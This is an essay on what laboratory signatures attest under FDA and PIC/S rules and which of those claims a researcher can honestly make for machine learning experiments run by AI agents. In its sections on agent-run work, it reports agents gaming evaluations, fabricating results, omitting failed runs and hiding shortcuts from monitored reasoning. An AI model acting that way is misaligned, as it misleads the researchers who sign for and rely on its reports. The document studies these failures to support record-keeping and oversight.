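# What a signature attests in laboratory records: authorship, review, approval and witnessing, and which of these a person can honestly claim for a machine learning experiment run by an AI agent

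## What a signature on a laboratory record says

A laboratory record is a written or electronic account of what somebody did, when, with which materials and instruments, and what resulted. A signature on the record ties a named person to a claim about the work. It may mean that the signer did the experiment, that they checked the write-up, or that the laboratory may now act on the result. Medicines regulators have long pressed signers to state which of these they mean, and in US patent practice a second person customarily signs notebook pages as "read and understood". Signing has become awkward in machine learning research, where an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step work by itself, such as writing code, launching runs and reporting results) can do most of an experiment and leave a person with a record to sign. Whether that person can sign honestly depends on what the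 signature means.

Here is an invented but ordinary case. A laboratory at a drug factory measures how much active ingredient a batch of tablets holds, and finds 98.7 per cent of the amount on the label. Under the number stand three lines:

- Performed by: A. Ruiz, 3 March, 14:10
- Reviewed by: B. Osei, 4 March, 09:30
- Approved by: C. Lindqvist, 4 March, 16:45

Ruiz claims to have weighed and dissolved the tablets, run the instrument and entered the readings. Osei claims to have gone through Ruiz's finished record and compared it, presumably with the written test method and its limits. He doesn't claim to have done any of Ruiz's work, and may never have entered the room. By signing, Lindqvist releases the result so that the factory can use it to decide what happens to the batch. She need not have redone any of the calculations.

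None of the three signers directly claims that the tablets contain 98.7 per cent. That conclusion depends on what they do claim and on a good deal that none of them signed for, such as the balance being in calibration. If the number were wrong because of a balance fault that no check in the record could reveal, all three signatures would still be honest. If Ruiz was at lunch and a colleague ran the test correctly under her name, the record would contain a correct number and a false signature.

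### The American rule

The best-known rule on stating what a signature means is 21 CFR 11.50, a section of the US regulations on food and drugs. The current text, in eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". This information must appear in every human-readable form of the record, on screen or on paper, and the keeper of the record must protect it with the same controls as the record itself. Witnessing is not among the four examples, but the words "such as" leave the list open, so a laboratory can add a witness line.

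The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the rule in 1997 with a preamble that answers public comments on the proposed version. Three of the numbered replies in FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) establish the section's purpose.

Comment 98 came from people who did not want to store the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature inside the record. Their software could store a link or a code instead and generate the words when someone opened or printed the file. The agency agreed and reworded the section, because it wanted anyone who read the record, on the day of signing or years later, to be able to tell who signed, when, and in what sense. If an export omits the meaning, the reader can see who signed but has to guess what the signature meant.

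In comment 99, someone objected that none of this would protect against inaccurate entries. The agency did not dispute that, but replied that the purpose was to document the signer, the time and the meaning unambiguously, which it considered necessary "to document individual responsibility and actions". It also explained why electronic records needed a rule when paper records mostly had not. A paper form usually has the signer's name in print and "performed by", "reviewed by" or "approved by" beside the signature, whereas entering a login code and password leaves no printed name or statement of meaning.

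So a complete set of signatures under 11.50 is not, by itself, evidence that the numbers are right. The FDA's protections against bad data are in other sections of Part 11, the set of rules that contains 11.50. They include validation of the computer system, limits on access, and audit trails, which are time-stamped logs that software writes without relying on the person who enters the data.

Comment 100 was a request to limit the section to records that a regulation requires people to sign. The FDA refused, so the section also covers voluntary signatures. It reasoned that if a record is important enough to sign, its readers need the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature. Its example was a management message to employees that might later matter in litigation. The FDA also widened the section to cover handwritten signatures on electronic records.

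The agency said in a neighbouring reply that a user code cannot replace the printed name, partly because it wanted the printed name to impress on signers the importance of what they were doing. One commenter feared that stating the meaning would require lengthy explanations and the signer's credentials, and the agency answered that the statement need only show what the act of signing meant, for example "review". That is easy to comply with, but a reader who sees only "review" cannot tell which criteria Osei used or how much of the record he opened. The reader must look for that in the laboratory's procedures, which may not state it. Another commenter asked about putting the meaning into a digital certificate, the file that ties a cryptographic key to a person. The agency did not expect to find it there, because one person may use the same key to sign different records with different meanings.

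The FDA applies Part 11 only to electronic records that its regulations require someone to keep and to those submitted under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the Public Health Service Act. The records of an ordinary machine learning experiment fit neither category, so section 11.50 does not bind a researcher who signs logs that she keeps for herself and her colleagues. This is an inference from the regulation's scope, since it does not mention such research. Part 11 could apply if a company submitted the experiment's results to the FDA in support of a drug. Section 11.50 is still a useful standard to borrow for other experiments because it requires signers to state what their signatures mean.

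### The European drafts

European regulators are drafting something similar. Drug makers in the European Union follow a common guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectorates in many other countries use a parallel version through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Chapter 4 of the guide, on documentation, and Annex 11, on computerised systems, both cover signatures. The current Annex 11, from 2011, does not require a signature's meaning to be stated. In July 2025 the regulators published drafts of both parts and of a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists clearer requirements for electronic records and signatures among the aims.

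PIC/S's *Chapter 4* gives the same four examples of what a signature can mean as the FDA, and adds conditions on the signer. The signer should be qualified and authorised for the task or review. The company should define the signer's role and make sure that the role and qualification fit the meaning of the signature. A trainee who signed as approver would not meet these conditions, even if every figure in the record were correct.

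Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 11*, software should make it clear to users when they are signing and, where applicable, prompt them for the meaning of the signature, "e.g. reviewer or approver". Users should authenticate again to sign, even if they are already logged in. The displayed signature should include the signer's full name and username, the date and time, and, where applicable, the signer's role and the meaning of the signature. If somebody changes a signed record, the system should either block the change or show the record as unsigned, so a signature applies only to the version that was signed. The draft applies these requirements only where GMP requires a signature, which is a narrower scope than the FDA's and much like the limit that the FDA rejected in comment 100.

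None of this was in force by mid-November 2026. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group drafted the texts with PIC/S, first planned to finish Chapter 4 in the first quarter of 2026. EMA's current plan, *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), gives the fourth quarter as the target for sending the final texts of all three documents to the European Commission, which then has to publish them. The PIC/S news page, whose latest item dates from 12 November 2026, records no adoption of any of the three. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), published on 17 November, still calls Annex 22 a draft.

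The recent revision of Annex 19, on reference and retention samples, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps can take. The working group adopted its final text in June 2025, according to Neary (2026), *General Regulatory Update*, a talk by a manager at the Irish medicines regulator. The PIC/S page records that the Commission published the text on 23 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 24 September, fifteen months after the group adopted it. This is only one case, and the Commission may move faster on texts that industry has been waiting for, but the new signature rules probably won't apply by January 2027.

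### Stating a fact and making a commitment

The four standard meanings of a signature can be false in different ways, although forms list them together as if they were the same kind of claim.

"Performed by A. Ruiz" is a statement about the past. If Ruiz did not run the test on 3 March, her signature is false, whatever her rank, training or intentions. Osei's is likewise false if he did not examine the record. Witness signatures are also statements about the past, but they can make either of two claims. A witness to the act was present and saw the work. A witness to the page did not see the work but read and understood the written record on a given date, which is the claim in the old notebook formula.

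Lindqvist's "approved by" signature gives approval, whereas the other lines report events. The result is on hold until she signs, and then the factory may use it. Her approval can't be true or false, but it is unauthorised if she had no authority to release results. It is also empty, though formally in order, if she wasn't deciding anything when she signed, for example because she clicked through forty records in two minutes. Someone who signs to take responsibility likewise undertakes to answer for the work, whoever performed it. That undertaking is empty if the signer has no way to find out what happened and no power to put it right.

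Neither set of regulators draws this line in so many words. The European drafters, taken literally, put every signature on one side of it, since they define a signature as representing "the legally binding will of the signatory". Their conditions on the signer are likewise about authority. A fully qualified analyst who signs for a test that her equally qualified colleague ran would meet all of them. She falls foul of a different part of the PIC/S draft, the part on data integrity, where records have to be truthful and a reader has to be able to identify the individual or computerised system that performed each task. (A machine can therefore be the performer of a step under the draft, while the duty to sign falls on named personnel.)

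Two of the FDA's 1997 replies come closer to this distinction. One commenter wanted supervisors to be able to replace a subordinate's signature on a record with their own. The agency did not object to supervisors signing to endorse or confirm a subordinate's work, but it regarded removing the original signature as falsification. A supervisor can therefore add her own commitment to Ruiz's assertion, but she cannot take the assertion over, because she did not run the test. In the second reply, the agency allowed one person to sign on behalf of another, provided that he signs his own name and the record shows in what capacity he is acting, as when people write "for" above somebody else's signature block on paper. Lindqvist's authority to approve can pass to a deputy in this way, but Ruiz cannot delegate having run the test.

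Every signature commits the signer to something. Part 11 requires firms to adopt written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, and this includes Ruiz. But she answers for her own statement and conduct, while a person who signs for responsibility answers for what other people or machines did. A signature for responsibility can also assert a fact. If the laboratory's procedure defines "approved" as "I have confirmed that the review is complete", each of Lindqvist's approvals includes a claim that can be false. A reader therefore needs the procedure to know what "approved" means.

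Real records mix assertions and commitments. In the batch processing record that PIC/S describes, which is the history of one batch of medicine, the operator who performed each significant step initials it, and where appropriate so does the person who checked it. Each of these initials is an assertion about one step. Any departure from the instructions needs a signed authorisation, and the person responsible for the processing operations approves the record. The authorisation and the approval are commitments. An honest authorship claim can be as narrow as a single step, since an operator who did steps two and five signs only for those steps.

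Authorship is the most ambiguous of the four meanings because it can refer to doing the work or to making the record. In the tablet test, Ruiz did both. If she had read the weights aloud while a colleague typed them in, she would have been the performer of that step (whoever or whatever carried it out) and the colleague would have been the recorder (whoever or whatever wrote it down). Each could honestly sign for their own part, but a reader could not tell which part from the word "author" alone. Authorship of a published paper is a separate matter with its own conventions.

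These are the claims, with the least that has to hold before a person can honestly make each one:

| Signature | What the signer claims | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | I did this work, or I made this record | The signer did the part in question, and the record shows which part |
| Review | I examined this record | The signer examined the finished record against stated criteria |
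| Approval | I authorise this | The signer had the authority, and made a decision |
| Responsibility | I will answer for this work | The signer accepts the duty and has the means to carry it out |
| Witness to the act | I saw this done | The signer was present and saw the work |
| Witness to the page | I read and understood this | The signer read the record on the date given and understood it |

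## Before signing: what an agent-run experiment leaves on record

Each of those claims is about work or a record of it, so a signer needs to know what the work left behind and who recorded it. Ruiz's tablet test left a weight, an instrument reading and a page of entries, and if something looked odd, Osei could ask her about it. When an AI agent runs a machine learning experiment, nearly everything left behind is a file, and the agent may have written most of them. Osei could question the agent too, but its answers would also be text it had written.

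More and more people are in his position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to follow work inside AI companies. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. None of the work reached the top grade, full autonomy. The figure is uncertain because the company's own models did the grading, but it implies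 that about a quarter of the work has a human supervisor who didn't do most of it.

### From the question to the report

In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe an agent-run project in enough detail to follow the records it left. They asked whether spare computer memory could improve Muon, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training). Their agent worked for over twenty hours without human intervention and documented more than 40 experiments.

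The researchers supplied the question, an existing body of code and some computing time. Their messages to the agent are the record of what they asked for. In this setup the agent then asks about scope and metrics, and writes the project's instructions into a file that it rereads at the start of every session. Someone who opens that file a month later could easily mistake the agent's paraphrase for the researchers' own words.

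**Specification.** The agent drafts a plan, and the researcher approves it or asks for changes. The approval may be just a typed "go ahead" in the session's transcript. Because the agent can edit the plan file afterwards, a later reader can check the experiment against the original plan only if a copy from before the first run still exists.

**Code.** The agent writes the code and saves it with Git, the standard program for keeping versions of files. Git computes an identifier for each saved snapshot, called a commit, from everything in it, so changing one character produces a different identifier. That identifier is the code version, and anyone who has it can retrieve the exact files. But in the loop that Zimmer and colleagues prescribe, the commit comes after the evaluation and the write-up, so the snapshot holds the files as they were once the result was known. Git also takes the author's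 name from its settings, so an agent working in a researcher's account can leave forty commits under her name that look very much like authorship signatures.

**Launch.** A settings file lists the choices for a run, such as how long to train, how much data to use at a time, and the random seed (a number that fixes the program's chance choices). Agents usually write these files, and options typed at launch can override them. A program can also compute a hash, a short string derived from the whole dataset. Two runs with the same data hash used the same data, though that data may still have been wrong for the question. On a shared cluster, the scheduler that assigns machines usually keeps its own record of each job's start time, end time and errors, listed under the account that submitted the job, which is often the researcher's.

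**Runs.** During a run, the training program prints a log of steps, losses and scores. The log is more trustworthy than prose because nobody types it, but the agent may have written the program that prints it. Zimmer and colleagues caught their agent changing the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation". The change happened to improve the score and gave the agent's method an unfair advantage over the baselines, the existing methods it was compared with. The log of such a run would accurately record scores from a test that used the wrong number of samples.

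**Analysis.** The agent's scripts turn logs into averages, tables and plots. If the agent calculates a number while writing and never saves the calculation, the only record of that number is the sentence that contains it.

The agent's report has a section for each experiment, with its goal, hypothesis, method, results and analysis. Zimmer and colleagues instruct the agent: "If it is not in the report, it did not happen." The rule makes sense for a program that loses its working memory and has to reread its notes, but a signer who followed it would be trusting the agent to have left nothing out.

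### Whose hands the record was in

For a signer, the most important distinction is between the agent's report and the records that other software makes outside the agent's control. American rules on electronic records similarly require audit trails when the worker is a person. Whether the agent could have changed a record, or the program that produced it, matters more than whether the record is automatic.

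| Trace | Who or what writes it | What puts it beyond the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The researcher, or the agent with the researcher's approval | A dated copy, stored elsewhere before the first run |
| Code version | The agent writes the code, Git computes the identifier | A copy on a server that refuses changes to past commits |
| Settings and data hashes | The agent writes the settings, a program computes the hashes | Launch software that copies both into the run record |
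| List of jobs | The cluster's scheduler | Nothing further, if the agent has no administrator's rights |
| Run log | The training program | Evaluation code that the agent cannot edit, and storage that it cannot erase |
| Tables and plots | The agent's scripts | A rerun by someone else from the stored logs |
| Agent's report | The agent | Nothing, since it is the agent's own account |

The agent's written reasoning, which many systems save, should be treated as the same kind of evidence as its report. A signer might trust the reasoning more because it looks private. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning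 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### A ledger outside the agent's control

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system in which a control program with fixed rules, rather than the agent, keeps the record. A language model, the "manager", proposes one small change to an experiment at a time. A "worker" program, which in some tasks uses a second language model, makes the change and runs the training. The control program does everything else.

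Each trial follows the same course:

1. The control program writes a marker file to show that a trial has begun.
2. The manager proposes a change.
3. The control program checks that the change touches only permitted files. If it does not, the trial ends there as a failure.
4. The worker trains the model, and the control program reads the score from the log.
5. The control program labels the trial "kept" if the score beats the best so far, "discarded" if the run was valid but no better, and "failed" if it crashed or broke a rule.
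6. It adds one entry to a ledger and deletes the marker.

If the machine crashes during a run, the marker is still there at the next start, and the operator has to enter a failure before anything else can run. An entry contains the proposal and its rationale, the score, the decision and the type of failure. It also has references to the code change and the log, and a hash of the editable files as they stood before the run.

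Wong ran this system on six tasks: a small synthetic classification problem, two public datasets on bank customers, a code-speed exercise, a classifier for detector signals in physics, and the training of a small language model. By the paper's counts, 236 of the 1,445 trials improved on the best score so far, 662 were valid but no better, and 547 failed. Every trial has a ledger entry.

In one arm of the language-model task, the manager received no history of earlier trials, and all 120 trials crashed. A log that recorded only successes would have been empty, as if the arm had never run. The ledger does not show why the trials crashed. In the other arm, the manager received a history, and three of four series of trials found improvements. Wong calls the cause undetermined and does not conclude that memory helps, because the stored hashes do not confirm that all the series started from the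 same files.

To measure how many trials a less careful system leaves out of its records, Wong ran a matched comparison on two of the tasks, with 50 further trials under the control program and 50 in a loop that logged only valid trials. A separate observation log counted everything the loop executed. All 30 of the loop's trials on the language-model task failed, and none appeared in its ledger. On one of the bank tasks, 13 of 20 were missing, leaving seven valid trials and no sign that anything had gone wrong. In total, the ledger omitted 43 of the loop's 50 trials, while the control program recorded all 50 of its own. A reviewer who sampled the ledger could not have found the missing trials, since a sample can only include trials that were recorded.

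The 43 are the trials that failed, which the loop was designed to leave out. Wong chose the two tasks to span a range of failure rates, so 86 per cent does not indicate how much an ordinary laboratory loses.

The control program's perfect score also means less than it seems to because, as Wong says, completeness follows from the way the program works. A trial counts as having complete provenance (a full chain of evidence) if its entry has five identifiers, for the proposal, the code change, the run, the score and the decision. The program derives all five from the trial's own number, so their presence shows only that it filled in the entry. The evidence is in the logs and code changes the entry refers to. Wong released the ledgers but not those files, so an outsider can recompute the counts but can't check an entry against its log.

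The content hashes were more useful. They showed that in 15 series on the detector task, the system had failed to restore the training file to its starting state, which spoiled the comparison. Wong reran all 15, but the rerun scripts, which sit outside the control program, deleted the earlier ledgers and reused their names. Even if one program only ever adds entries to a ledger, any other program with access to the disk can change or delete the file. One surviving ledger also has a small irregularity, because a crash left the first trial slot with no entry and the second with two.

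Wong did not test whether people with such a ledger find errors faster or more often than people without one, and names this as the next experiment. A faithful entry can also record a poor decision. In one series of 20 trials, four "kept" changes raised the score from 0.7747 to 0.7827, which is within the range that the unchanged program produced with different random seeds.

### How agents' reports go wrong

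Most agent-run experiments have no such ledger, so the accuracy of the agent's own account matters a great deal. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that ran for 417 hours and produced 166 machine learning papers, from idea to manuscript, with no human intervention during execution. They designed it to account for the ways agents drift from a plan. An agent may add experiments that nobody requested, change the criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. Because the same agent runs the work and reports on it, these departures are hard to detect afterwards. Tang and colleagues don't report how often each happens. Zimmer and colleagues saw a related problem in their early experiments, where the agent would announce a full evaluation and then skip it.

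FARS has several defences against drift. Ordinary software gives the agent one item of the plan at a time, a second agent compares the proposed work with the original proposal, and the software checks that the outputs are complete. The system saves code, logs and results as it goes, and the human reviewers had access to all of them. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. Despite the defences, they recorded an integrity problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (28 per cent). They mentioned fabricated results in 21 reviews and recorded a formal violation in 16 of those. These figures are rough, since 45 of the papers had only one reviewer and the developers organised the exercise themselves.

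*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of errors these are, using the results of Into the Unknown, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent studies in computing and the physical sciences. A language model had judged each of the 135 papers against the agent's files, and only 21 passed its integrity check, which a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. The common faults were mismatches between the write-up and the work. The description of the method failed to match the code in 52 per cent of the criteria that tested for it, whereas signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, appeared in about 1 per cent. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs had 320, and another reported ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

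The pass rate depends heavily on the agent and on the judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 11 times out of 15, and six of the nine agents never passed. The official judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which might raise suspicions of bias, but a judge from another company, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the agents' makers in the same order on a sample of 30 submissions. It passed 12 of the 30, while the official judge passed six.

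Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 traced back to the right result and 53 did not. Six of the 53 had no source in the available files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong place: a standard deviation presented as an error, one seed's result presented as an average, a baseline's score credited to the new method. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed, so 53 in 211 is not a general error rate. After correction for the sampling, about four in five unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place.

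Someone checking a report by searching the logs for its numbers would have accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers in these data. The reader has to find out which run produced each number and whether the report credits it to that run.

Other studies did find fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, as finding fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of inspected cases, though agents have changed a good deal since then. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an automated reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time), the writing agent often made some up, and its review score improved. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results did not reliably stop it unless it also received enough real ones.

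Omission is harder to see. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues also summarise, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the improvement was left once the researcher removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules. Every number in such a report could be correct and traceable, and a reader would need a full list of runs to find the problem.

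*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two agent-written papers whose code and raw model calls the researchers read. They found five cases in which a subagent (a helper given part of the work by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five, so none reached the final draft. Two papers are too few to give a rate, but the outcome suggests that checking results against the files works when some part of the system does it.

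### What must exist before anyone signs

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 automated research systems, sets a useful minimum for the trace of a run: the random seed, the prompts, the model, the tools it used and the outputs, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A screenshot or a selected part of the transcript is not enough. Of the 24 systems, 83 per cent came with released code, but only 38 per cent met the survey's standard of an artifact that others could rerun. Drawing on that standard and on the failures above, a signer should expect to find:

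- The specification as it stood before the first run, with a date on every later change. Someone who only approves the launch needs just this item.
- A list of every run, including crashes and abandoned attempts, from software that the agent cannot edit or switch off.
- For each run, the code version from the moment of launch, the settings actually used, the data hashes, the random seed, the start and end times, and the outcome.
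- The raw logs and outputs, in storage where the agent can add files but cannot delete or replace them.
- For each number in the agent's report, the run and the file it came from.
- The performer and the recorder of each step, named separately where they differ.

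## Signing as author: who did the work and who wrote it down

US drug regulation has one of the plainest forms of the authorship signature. Under 21 CFR 211.194(a)(7), which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces in full, a drug maker must keep the initials or signature of "the person who performs each test" and the date or dates of each laboratory test. A supervisor who only planned the test can't sign as that person, and neither can a colleague who only typed up the numbers.

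The date is the date of the work, but section 11.50 requires the date and time of signing, so an electronic record that has to satisfy both rules needs both. "Performed by: A. Ruiz, 3 March, 14:10" shows when Ruiz signed. If she ran the test on 2 March, the record has to show that date too, and then her late signature is still honest.

The laboratory must also keep a description of the sample, the method, the weights, every graph from the instruments and all the calculations. Ruiz's name gives a reader someone to ask about anything she didn't think worth writing down, such as a tablet that took oddly long to dissolve. An inspector can also use the name to look up her training. Section 211.25(a), in the eCFR, requires everyone engaged in making a drug, which in these regulations includes testing it, to have the education, training and experience for their assigned functions. The firm can also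 hold Ruiz to what she entered, as long as nobody else can sign as her. FDA therefore requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual and forbids firms to reassign it. If a signature relies on a code and password, the firm must also set it up so that misuse would take at least two people acting together.

The American good laboratory practice rules, which cover safety studies done before trials in people, require "the person entering the data" to sign or initial and date each entry (21 CFR 58.130(e), reproduced in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*). When Ruiz reads out the weights and a colleague records them, the drug-testing rule calls for her signature, but the safety-study rule calls for his. Ruiz can vouch for what the balance showed because she read it, but her colleague can vouch only that he wrote down the figures he heard.

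The safety-study rule doesn't require anyone to sign readings collected automatically, but the laboratory must identify "the individual responsible for direct data input" at the time of input. Any later change must leave the original entry legible and record the reason, the date and the name of the individual responsible. The exception makes sense for an instrument that writes thousands of readings by itself. But the person named may not have entered any data, so readers shouldn't take the name as a claim that the person did.

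The log that a training program prints fits the exception fairly well, and the responsible individual would be whoever set up the program and its logging. An agent's report fits it badly, because the agent writes the report and chooses what goes into it, much as a person would, yet there is no "person entering the data" to sign. Neither rule binds an ordinary machine learning laboratory, but one that borrowed the "entered by" line from a form of this kind would have nobody to name there for an agent's report.

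### When a colleague holds the pen

The person doing the work sometimes can't write it down, so a second person, a scribe, keeps the record. An operator in sterile gloves would risk contaminating the product by picking up a pen, and a pathologist in the middle of a post-mortem has both hands full. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, described the use of scribes as "exceptional" in *Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance* (2015), which it has since withdrawn. Its current guidance, *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), is slightly less strict and permits scribes "where justified". Its examples are sterile work, post-mortems in laboratory studies, and operators who have difficulty with the language or with writing.

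The MHRA attaches conditions. The scribe writes while the work is going on. The record identifies both the person performing the task and the person completing the record. Wherever possible the performer countersigns, which the regulator accepts will happen afterwards. An approved procedure sets out which activities may use a scribe at all. (For good laboratory practice, where the post-mortem example belongs, an advisory document that the OECD issued in September 2021 now takes precedence, according to MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018).)

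When the performer and the scribe both sign, each can attest to just the part they know. The scribe's record becomes false if they write it from memory that evening, or if they sign the "performed by" line because it is the only line on the form. The performer's countersignature is weak if they sign a week's entries on Friday without reading them.

An agent can easily act as scribe for a researcher who runs an experiment by hand, reads the agent's notes the same day and countersigns them. A researcher who watches an agent's runs and writes them down can honestly sign as recorder, though there is no performer to countersign. But usually the agent both performs the work and records it. The MHRA's arrangement depends on two people being present, and in this case nobody is. The closest substitute for the second observer is a run record that the agent can't edit.

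FDA allows a person to sign "for" a colleague (comment 91 of its 1997 preamble), but that doesn't let them honestly sign a "performed by" line for work they didn't do. Suppose Ruiz runs a test and leaves the company before signing for it. "B. Osei for A. Ruiz" would at least show who signed, but it wouldn't give Osei firsthand knowledge of the test. He can write a statement of his own: "The instrument log shows that A. Ruiz ran this test on 3 March. Entered by B. Osei on 10 March, after she had left."

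The same form is useful to a researcher once her agent has finished and the session has closed. She can report in her own name what the run record shows, and give the date she looked at it. She cannot sign "for" the agent, because signing for someone relies on that person's authority to sign, and the agent has none. An agent that signs with her login is in effect using her signature, which Part 11 does not allow even a colleague to do. Agents working in a researcher's account do something close to this whenever they save code under her name.

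### When a machine did the step

Drug manufacturers had to deal with machines doing people's work long before language models existed. Several manufacturing rules require one person to do a step and another to check it. These rules cover weighing ingredients, adding them to the batch, calculating the yield, cleaning major equipment, and every significant step in the batch record. If a computer-controlled system adds an ingredient, only one of the two required people is involved.

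FDA answered in 1978 that it would be enough for a person to verify that the system was working properly. Firms kept asking, so in 2008 the agency wrote the answer into the regulation as 21 CFR 211.68(c). The current text, in eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, lets automated equipment satisfy the two-person requirement for those listed operations if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The equipment replaces the person who would have done the step, but a person still has to do the check.

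Companies asked for more, and FDA's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) records the arguments. Some commenters said that a validated system with real-time alarms needed no human check. FDA disagreed because computers malfunction and someone needs to verify that even a validated system is operating as planned. Another commenter suggested counting the validation itself as the check, with a person confirming only that it was up to date. FDA rejected this because that person would not learn how the equipment had performed this time. It also rejected a proposal to let automated equipment both perform a step and check it.

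FDA conceded one point. The proposed text had the person verify that the equipment performed the operations "accurately", and some readers took this to mean repeating every calculation by hand. FDA hadn't intended that, so it changed the wording. How often and how closely to check depends on the system, and FDA doesn't expect anyone to watch every addition of an ingredient.

Commenters asked FDA to extend the new paragraph to section 211.194, so that one person could suffice where automated equipment runs a laboratory test. FDA declined, replying that when equipment runs such a test, "typically a person initiates the test" and makes sure that the equipment is correct and operates properly. That person is already assisting in or overseeing the test, and a second person reviews the records. The laboratory test therefore still has a human performer, who uses the machine, unlike the factory case,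 where the machine has replaced the performer.

This FDA passage helps in deciding whether a person "ran" an automated experiment. Suppose Ruiz loads thirty samples into an instrument that measures them overnight while she sleeps. On FDA's reasoning, she still performed the test because she started it, chose the equipment and made sure it worked. A researcher who writes the settings, starts a training script and looks through the log in the morning is in much the same position, so she ran the experiment.

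An agent takes over the acts that this reasoning relies on. It picks the program, starts the run and decides whether the output looks right, perhaps forty times in a night. When FDA wrote "typically" in 2008, it was describing instruments that a person had to start. If an agent ran tests this way in a drug laboratory, FDA's reason for excluding laboratories from 211.68(c) would no longer hold, but the rule would still exclude them, and 211.194(a)(7) would still require a person's signature. The firm would presumably have to keep a person in the performer's role until FDA changed its requirements.

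Chromatography Online's *How Static are Static Data?* quotes PIC/S guidance from 2021 under which the person generating the record signs and dates the printout from a simple balance, because such a device offers little opportunity to influence how the data appear. Unlike a balance, an agent can choose a flattering subset of the data, as when Zimmer and colleagues' agent changed the number of evaluation samples.

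### Three things a researcher might write

A researcher asks an agent to find out whether a change improves a model. The agent writes the code, launches the runs, analyses the logs and writes the report. The researcher then has to sign something as author.

**"I ran this experiment"** is true only if the researcher started the runs, or most of them, knowing which program, data and settings they used, and was in a position to notice if they went wrong. It doesn't matter if an agent wrote the script, just as it doesn't matter that Ruiz didn't build her instrument. If the agent supplies a command and the researcher pastes it in unread, she can honestly say only "I launched this run", because she did nothing to make sure it was the right one. If the agent launched the runs, "I ran this experiment" is false, even if she owns the account, pays for the computing and understands the results perfectly.

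**"I directed it"** is harder to test, because "directed" can describe very different degrees of involvement. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) offers a usable standard called guidance control, a term from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Under this standard, the researcher frames the problem, evaluates the proposed approach, examines the evidence and decides what to do with the results. She can correct, repeat, redirect or reject the work while it is still going on. The agent may carry out the entire experiment, but formal attribution without substantive control doesn't meet the standard.

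A signer who writes "directed" should be able to point to decisions. The session transcript will show what she decided and when, such as cutting a comparison, sending the agent back to rerun a baseline, or stopping an unproductive line of work. A rough test is whether the experiment would have come out the same without any of her messages after the first. If it would, she commissioned the experiment but didn't direct it. Being able to stop the agent isn't enough either, if she wasn't watching. "Directed" would overstate the researchers' role in the twenty-odd hours that Zimmer and colleagues' agent worked alone, whatever they did before and after.

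A researcher can sign "I specified it and the agent ran it" only if she wrote the specification herself and has a copy that predates the first run. Often the agent drafted the plan and she only typed "go ahead", in which case the true statement is "I approved the agent's plan." The agent must also have run what she specified. If it added experiments or dropped a baseline, she should list the departures or leave those runs out of her claim.

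The second half is a statement about something she didn't do and probably didn't watch. She knows it from the list of jobs and the run records, so it is better to write that down. The result might look like this:

- Specified by: M. Haddad, 9 November, 16:20 (copy saved before the first run)
- Run by: AI agent, 9 to 10 November, 14 runs, 2 of them crashed
- Report written by: the same agent
- Signed: M. Haddad, 11 November, 10:05, as author of the specification. "The job list and run records show that the agent ran the rest."

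For most agent-run work, this third form is the one a person can honestly sign. By signing it, Haddad doesn't claim that the specification was sensible, or that she has compared the report with the logs, which would be a reviewer's claim. She also doesn't claim to have watched what happened on the night of the 9th, so nobody will waste time asking her about it if a number later turns out to be wrong.

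### Naming the agent

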